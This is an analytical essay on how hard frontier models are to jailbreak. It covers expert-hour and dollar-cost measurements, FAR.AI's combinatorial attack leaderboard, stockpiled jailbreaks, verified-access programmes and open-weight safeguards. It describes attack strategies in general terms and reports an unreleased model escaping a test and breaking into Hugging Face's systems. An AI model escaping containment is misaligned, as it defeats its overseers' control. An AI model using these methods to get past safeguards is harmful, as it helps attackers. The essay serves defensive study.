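In June, Fable 5's filter had no known universal jailbreak, which was the standard Anthropic had set itself, but it did have a narrow one. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026) counted 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the shutdown cut Fable 5's testing short. A government that withdraws a model over any single bypass would treat all three alike. Under such a rule, a developer gains nothing with the authorities by making jailbreaks rarer or harder to produce unless it eliminates them.

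Whether a defence has won therefore depends partly on how much failure people decide to accept, and in June nobody had decided that in advance. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this shouldn't become normal procedure. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. Early access gives officials time to find a jailbreak before the public does, but they still need a rule for deciding whether a jailbreak should stop the release.

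By September, Anthropic had designed the filters of Fable 5.1, the next version, to let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get in June.

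## What it costs to jailbreak a model: two measurement efforts

Anthropic and the US government had no common measure of how hard Fable 5 was to jailbreak. Two organisations publish figures that could serve as one. The UK AI Security Institute records how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, estimates how much money an attacker would spend. Both are trying to measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, which is F in the condition for a profitable attack.

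### Expert hours

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold difference in the time needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Both tests used requests about biological misuse. The earlier model took ten minutes, because a public attack still worked. The later one took more than seven hours, and the testers had to invent a new attack. The institute doesn't name the models, so the difference may reflect how careful their developers were as much as six months of progress.

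Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave more of its figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology but ten minutes for other harmful requests. The time also varied widely between developers, from about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models to about five hours for others.

Davies argues that these gains come from deliberate investment rather than from models becoming more intelligent. When he started, some people expected smarter models to understand when somebody was manipulating them. The institute checked this with results from a public attack competition it ran with Gray Swan, an AI security company. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, which means differences in capability accounted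 for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that investment made the difference. The gap between five hours and ten minutes is better evidence, because both tests used the same model, with the same intelligence. Part of the gap may exist because fewer legitimate uses resemble biological misuse, which makes it easier to block. Still, the institute found that resistance mostly followed the effort a company put into building and testing its defences. It also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its filter doesn't keep up, for example when the model understands a language that the filter doesn't.

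In May 2026 the institute's team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The 2025 biology test took slightly longer, at seven hours, but requests outside biology took only ten minutes that year. If those requests are the fair comparison, safeguards against hacking requests had become much stronger.

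### What an hour count leaves out

Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric". One problem is that they count the expert's time but not the software's. The New York Times watched his team break a chatbot with a custom program that sent it thousands of automated prompts. Such a program might take months to write, but if the team already had it, an hour count would include only the minutes spent starting it.

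The testers also improve. By late 2025 the team had been attacking models for two years, and Davies said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. A model that holds out for six hours in 2026 may therefore be much better defended than one that held out for seven in 2025. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but it gives no figure.

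Each published time also seems to come from a single search, so it depends partly on luck. If a tester had the same chance of success in every hour of work, the times for two equally resistant models would differ by a factor of 42 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The 2025 difference is probably real, especially since breaking the second model took a new attack, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

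Hours also don't measure how much harm the answers could do. The institute notes that a model may comply with a request but give information that is inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. But its jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so inaccuracy may give little protection. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks on criteria similar to those of Anthropic's draft severity scale (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). A developer could combine such a grade with a measure of effort.

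In covert tests in spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got feasible plans for a physical attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each (Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026)). Each chatbot faced one scenario, about either explosives or the electrical grid, and unlike in the institute's tests, nobody had to find a technique that would work on other requests.

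### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI wanted a test it could repeat on every model under the same conditions. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations that the software picked at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose.

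The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were for technical content that is harmful whatever the user's stated purpose, and the other half stated a harmful aim. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that passed this second round were tested on all 72 in the domain. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

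| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

On the two weaker models, expertise raised the share of combinations that worked from 6.3% to 77% (Grok 4.5) and from 1.8% to 46% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The expert did not tailor attacks to either model and mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random search. An attacker with similar experience would usually need to try only one or two combinations on Grok.

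These counts are probably too low, because the automated judges missed 23.6% of the real successes among 600 answers that FAR.AI's red team labelled by hand. If the misses fell evenly across requests, a combination would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology, where the judges missed a third, even a perfect jailbreak would score below 75%. The misses must have been somewhat less even than that, because ten of the expert's combinations did qualify in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the judges' errors make this result less reassuring. The errors matter less for the two strongest developers, because the team read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no jailbreaks after rechecking disputed cases.

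Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But they chose requests about weapons and cyberattacks and required specific, usable answers. Zhu and colleagues' work on Claude also suggests that the most capable models lose little accuracy when jailbroken. Severity is a reason to examine the 249 Gemini jailbreaks more closely, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks produced none in Claude or GPT.

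FAR.AI uses the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model falls short if any of the known or easily discovered attacks in the test can reliably get harmful help from it. Two of the four leading models failed this modest test. Failing shows that a model's developer has left out protections that competitors already use, though a model that passes may still be insecure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

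Comparing old and new models also supports Davies's view of investment. Grok 4.5 was not safer overall than Grok 4.3. It fixed the older model's biology weaknesses but had about as many universal jailbreaks or more in each of the other four domains. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on several layers of defence.

### How finding nothing gives a lower bound

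Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 tries doesn't prove that none exist, but it limits how common they can be. If a share p of all the combinations work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

If more than 0.3% of the combinations worked, a search this large would have had a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one. This limit on the success rate comes from the statistical rule of three, which sets it at about 3 divided by the number of tries. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker needs about 334 tries on average to find a combination that works, so the true average is at least that high with 95% confidence.

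A 0.3% success rate would still leave about 300,000 working jailbreaks among the more than 100 million possible combinations. The 334 is also an average, so some attackers will succeed sooner. If the true rate is 0.3%, someone who tries only 33 combinations has nearly a 10% chance of success.

To turn tries into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests and fully tests only the promising ones. The full test takes 103 requests, enough to distinguish a combination that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The expected cost is roughly

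price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried.

The last factor falls when more of the combinations work and rises when the successful ones are very similar, which the team measures by how many techniques they share. Ten versions of one trick amount to a single weakness, so an attacker is less likely to find it than to find any of ten unrelated ones.

When no combination works, this formula gives an infinite cost, so the team replaces the number of expected successes with 3. Dividing 1,000 by 3 gives 333.3, which rounds up to the same 334 combinations. The table shows the results with and without screening.

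| Domain | Grok 4.5, screening | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

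These figures differ from the headline numbers of $58 and $278, which are FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The choice of method also changes how cyber compares with Grok's other domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for cyber, making it Grok's weakest domain, but by the second method cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains that the search broke into. The models rank in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

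The $14,200 floor needs particular caution. It is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, although the formula depends on each model's prices. Screening also barely changes it, although by the formula screening should lower it. Fully testing 334 combinations takes about 34,400 requests, so $14,200 works out at 41 cents each. An attacker who screened each combination with eight requests and found nothing promising would send about 2,700 requests, which would cost $1,100 at the same price. The floor is therefore better read as a sign that random search is expensive than as the price of jailbreaking Fable 5.

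The leaderboard also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and can keep sending requests without losing any accounts. A newcomer could easily spend more than it indicates.

### The attacks it excluded

The leaderboard tests only combinations fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they call dynamic and which change according to the model's responses, because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat for 1,500 combinations and 360 requests. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to fail.

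This makes the zeros for Claude and GPT weaker evidence of security, since many image defences also passed fixed tests and then failed against adaptive attacks. The $14,200 isn't a minimum for an attacker who learns from each refusal. Judging by the institute's figures, such an attacker might pay much less. If an expert charges $200 an hour, six hours cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the leaderboard's figure. This excludes computing costs and the expert's years of training, but a criminal group that hires someone who already has the skills and tools doesn't have to pay for that training.

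FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two OpenAI models it tested. But the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's system card as described in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. The two results are compatible because OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before release and because the institute's experts could adapt. A specialist can jailbreak a model within a day even if it resists nearly all techniques from public forums.

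### Jailbreaks that attackers keep in reserve

Skilled attackers may also be saving their best jailbreaks. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* explains why with a simple theoretical model. Using a jailbreak risks exposing it to the developer, who will patch it. If the attacker waits, the jailbreak may stop working anyway, but the next AI model may be worth more to attack.

Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the time after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the time in which AI capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so the expected value of waiting for a time Δ is

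U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first part shrinks as the jailbreak ages and the second grows as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or roughly 1.44h − τ.

If the result is negative, the attacker should act at once. The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research group METR of how long a task AI models can complete. At that value, waiting makes sense only if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the attacker should wait just over four months, which raises the expected value by 22%. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months and the expected value nearly doubles.

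The conclusion depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured well. The essay mentions an estimate that undisclosed flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years. Jailbreaks of a well-defended model probably don't last nearly as long, because the developer can retrain its filters without waiting for users to install anything. 0DIN's counts of known jailbreaks give a rough idea of how long they last. If the counts come from a single collection of jailbreaks, most of those that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8, but few worked on Fable 5, which had much stricter filters.

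The model also assumes an attacker must choose between using a jailbreak now and saving it for later. A criminal who can use one with little risk of discovery has little reason to wait. The model leaves out competition from other attackers and the need for money today. Withholding seems most plausible for a government or a well-funded group that already stockpiles software flaws. According to the essay, some capable attackers may not be looking for jailbreaks yet because current models aren't useful enough to them.

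Well-meaning researchers can also keep jailbreaks out of view. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which shares its own results with developers before publishing them.

Withholding weakens any claim that rests on the absence of known attacks, such as Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It also weakens FAR.AI's test, which drew most of its techniques from public sources and would miss a method that only a few people know. It affects the institute's hour counts much less, because the institute's experts develop their own attacks and report how long they took. Those counts could still be too high if there is a secret method the experts haven't thought of.

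### Too few points for a trend

Published jailbreak times show one large improvement, from ten minutes to seven hours on biology. The few times published since then come from different domains and from testers whose tools kept improving. If times held steady at six or seven hours as attackers improved, that would fit the definition of a plateau, but two figures from different domains can't establish one.

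The leaderboard can't settle the matter either. Its July 2026 tests found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or their successors, so they can't show whether the newer models are more resistant. The only other developer with two models in the tests was xAI, and its newer Grok model did worse overall than the older one.

A newer series, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, may eventually do better. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and by December it covered 54 models on chemical and biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 on average to succeed against Astra and 18 against Neon. These rates are for individual requests, so they can't be compared directly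 with the institute's hours or FAR.AI's prices. But because even the best models score above zero, the series can still show whether later ones improve.

The evidence so far indicates that the effort needed to jailbreak a model rose sharply for the developers that invested most in defences. There have been too few comparable measurements since then to tell whether it has levelled off or is still rising. Jailbreaking these developers' models now takes about a day of expert work, which is a serious obstacle for a novice but a minor one for an organised group.

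## Restricting who can use a dangerous capability, and the problem of open weights

A filter that an expert can bypass in a day is weak protection if anyone with an email address can attack it. Developers have therefore begun to reserve the riskiest capabilities for customers whose identity and work they have checked. For these customers, developers no longer have to rely on a filter to judge from a request's wording whether the user is honest.

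### Who gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind for computer security. Anthropic's covers its Mythos models and recent versions of its less capable Opus and Sonnet lines. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
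| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit writing | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Every applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm usually has to show a credential, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. An in-house team must confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

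Approval loosens the filter but does not remove it. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every tier. Customers also need separate permission to use the programme on behalf of their own clients.

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. Its Blue tier, open to adults and organisations, reduces refusals on some models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards there. Only organisations in the Red tier can relax Astra's safeguards, and they need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. Individuals must register a physical security key and pass an identity check that includes government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

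Secure sign-in matters because an attacker can steal an approved account instead of applying for one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters who stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Approved Anthropic customers who use such keys must now replace them at least every seven days. This rule would have cut the thieves' access from three weeks to one, unless they could also steal the replacement key. From December 15, 2026, even the lowest tier must stop using long-lived keys.

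### What Anthropic records

Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days by default. This lets it look for attacks spread over many requests. When it introduced the rule in June, Anthropic promised to log each time a person looks at the data, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

Some companies can't let an outside supplier store their security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which software monitors records that stay on the customer's own servers. Until that is ready, eligible customers who already had an exemption can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic retaining their records. Anthropic therefore can't review past use by some of the customers who have its strongest model and loosest filter.

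### What everyone else receives

Other customers can use Fable. When its classifiers flag a request, a weaker Opus model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers also read attached files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

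Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge covers biology, AI development and attempts to copy the model, where its false positive rates are lowest, but not computer security. This raises F in the condition for a profitable attack, because someone searching for a jailbreak has to pay for failed attempts.

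Passing a request to a weaker model is safe only if the weaker model's help isn't dangerous. As ordinary models improve, a developer must either keep an older one running for these requests or filter the newer ones as well. Anthropic already does both. Opus 5 and 5.5 have their own classifiers, and Anthropic may pass the security requests those classifiers flag to Opus 4.8.

### Fraudulent accounts

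A ban has little effect if the attacker can return under another name. Anthropic's experience with distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, shows how often this happens. Developers routinely use distillation to make small models from their own large ones, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

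By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers, according to CyberScoop. It attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba, which by its own count involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

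Identity checks and fast detection have to work together, because making accounts more expensive achieves little if each one also lasts much longer. If an account costs *a* dollars and makes *b* exchanges before the developer closes it, it adds *a/b* dollars to the price of each exchange. The February figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, so $1 accounts would add 0.15 cents per exchange, and $100 accounts would add 15 cents, or $2.4 million for all three companies. If the 3,500 accounts in the later campaign lasted from May to July, each made about 43,000 exchanges, and even a $100 account would have added only about a quarter of a cent per exchange.

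To catch such campaigns sooner, Anthropic looks for coordinated behaviour across accounts, such as synchronised timing, shared payment methods and thousands of variations on one prompt. It also shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies.

Most of this concerns ordinary accounts, which require much less proof than access to Mythos does. But programmes that offer extra access also attract people who will lie to get it. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on student accounts, start-ups and security research programmes because fraudsters used these routes most.

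The cost per exchange hardly matters to someone who wants a few answers about a weapon. But to get those answers from a restricted model, they would have to show identification to a company that reports some misuse to the authorities, or find an approved user willing to take that risk for them.

Anthropic's September report gives encouraging but weak early evidence that the restrictions work. Of the misuse cases it describes, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos. However, the report includes only notable cases that Anthropic detected, and the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of that period. Attackers also achieved a great deal with less capable models. One group with apparent links to the Russian state used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

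### Reporting and patching jailbreaks

Developers who check users still have to patch jailbreaks, because Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos and anyone can try to get past its filter. Developers find some new jailbreaks in their logs and learn of others from researchers.

In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far the established practice for reporting software flaws could work for AI safeguards. Under that practice, a researcher privately tells the company about a flaw, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the finding. The agencies advised developers to define clearly what counts as a bypass, make reports easy to track and reproduce, and fix the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders to look for more.

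Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing most software flaws, because a patched jailbreak may work again after some rewording. A technique may also work on several companies' models, so the researcher has to warn all of them before publishing. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's security filter. The channel covers one model and doesn't give the industry a common procedure.

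### Objections to checking users

One objection to identity checks is the loss of privacy. Persona, an identity-checking company, holds the IDs and selfies that Anthropic's applicants submit, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal against a ban. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out using them for training or marketing but allows disclosure where the law requires it. Websites can check visitors with anonymous tokens, but an AI developer can't easily do the same because it needs to link a user's requests from day to day to notice a pattern. People who refuse the checks can still use the ordinary models, but without the abilities that the programme unlocks.

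The checks also exclude people with legitimate work. An independent researcher, however skilled, can't apply for the Red tier at either company, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. In an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considered the risk of someone compelling an organisation to hand over its access.

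Mistakes in verification add to this. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had turned them down after they passed the identity check, although Anthropic had accepted them instantly. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, but OpenAI has acknowledged removing an unspecified number of individuals from the Blue tier because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't overrule a verification decision.

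Anthropic's main answer is to give more defenders the results of Mythos without direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service for business customers that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't prompt the model, so they can't ask it to write an exploit. This removes much of the risk, but a list of unrepaired flaws would still be useful to somebody who managed to scan another organisation's software, so Anthropic still has to know who its customers are.

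David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, makes a more practical complaint in *The safety penalty* (2026). He argues that refusals slow defenders down during an attack, while attackers use models that don't refuse. His example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and the switch delayed its response.

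Approval in advance would help a security team in that position. Two days is a reasonable wait before anything goes wrong, but a long one in the middle of a break-in. Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that their models will still refuse some requests from approved users. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their model refuses and to keep a backup ready. This is sensible, but a backup that defenders can download, such as GLM-5.2, is also available to attackers.

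### How far open-weight models lag

Somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers, keep no logs and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer can't ban them, and releasing a safer version does nothing about the copies people have already downloaded.

The main protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Researchers measure the lag as the time since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. Using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January on its index of general ability. In October, Epoch put the gap in computer security at six to seven months.

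In the same comparison, the lag fell from almost ten months for the best open-weight model of December 2024 to between two and three and a half months for more recent ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public questions. The shorter estimates may therefore understate how far open-weight models trail on unfamiliar tasks, including an attacker's.

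### Safeguards inside the weights

An open-weight developer can still try to build a model that lacks dangerous knowledge and is hard to teach. The most direct way is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out biological information that could help with weapons. Their software first searched for suspicious terms, and a classifier then judged the documents that contained them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

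The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics but no worse on unrelated ones. The team then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing material. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had generally failed within a few dozen steps.

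By a rough calculation, that much retraining for a model of this size would take less than a day on one leading AI chip, so the computing is cheap. An attacker would have more trouble assembling the right text and judging whether the model has learned it, which takes expertise that a novice lacks.

*Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or the model could look it up. Filtering therefore protects best against attackers who don't know what to look for, and poorly against those who already have the documents and want help applying them.

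A later test suggests that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered medical knowledge from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual words or parts of words rather than whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. But their largest model was still far smaller than today's leading open-weight models, so the trend may not continue.

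Another approach is to train a finished model to resist retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method could withstand hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to the attacker's training set-up could defeat this defence and another. Many image defences had failed in much the same way. Filtering the training data has a sounder basis, because the attacker has to supply knowledge that was never in the model instead of uncovering knowledge that training had suppressed.

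Neither method helps much with computer security. Attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so a developer who filtered that knowledge out would end up with a model that is bad at programming.

### What a perfect filter would buy

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on the day of its release. Let J be the time until attackers have a jailbreak that unlocks it, and L the time until an open-weight model has the same ability without effective safeguards. Attackers get the ability after whichever time is shorter:

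T = min(J, L).

If the closed model's safeguards held forever, J would be infinite and T would equal L. On the current figures, a perfect filter would delay wide access by three or four months for general abilities and six to seven for computer security. A hosted rival with weak safeguards could shorten the delay further. A security jailbreak found in the eighth month gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so a filter that holds for seven months is nearly as useful as one that never fails.

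Each new model starts another delay, so the benefit repeats with every generation. As long as the filters hold and the lag stays the same, attackers always work with models that are L months old. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.3 months, as in the essay on stockpiled jailbreaks, a lag of six and a half months means attackers' models can handle tasks about a third as long as the newest models can. With a lag of three months, they can handle tasks about 60% as long. These figures assume that AI improves at attackers' tasks as fast as it does at the tasks behind the 4.3-month estimate.

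The delay helps most when defenders can use it to make lasting repairs. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software first. If open-weight models take another six months or so to catch up after the public release, those organisations have about eight months. Once users have installed the repair for a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them, even with a model that can find it.

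Installing the fixes can be the slow part. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A company that spends seven months finding flaws but is slow to deliver the fixes may lose much of the benefit of the delay.

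A delay of a few months helps less in biology, because developing and stockpiling vaccines or improving outbreak detection usually takes years. It would help most if governments used a series of such delays to finish work they had already begun. A delay also gives open-weight developers time to filter their training data before their models become capable enough to be dangerous.

Preventing distillation might lengthen the lag. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends in significant part on abilities copied from American models. The company competes with them and supports limits on selling them advanced chips, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody has measured how much of the progress comes from copying. Copying can begin quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic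 to the new model within 24 hours. A developer could slow this by keeping its strongest model in restricted release for longer, but honest customers without access would also have to wait longer to use it.

Open-weight developers could lengthen the lag by filtering their training data, or by testing each model for dangerous abilities and holding it back if necessary. But for any one ability, L depends on when somebody first releases a capable model without such precautions. If five developers filter out dangerous biology and a sixth with an equally capable model doesn't, attackers can download the sixth model.
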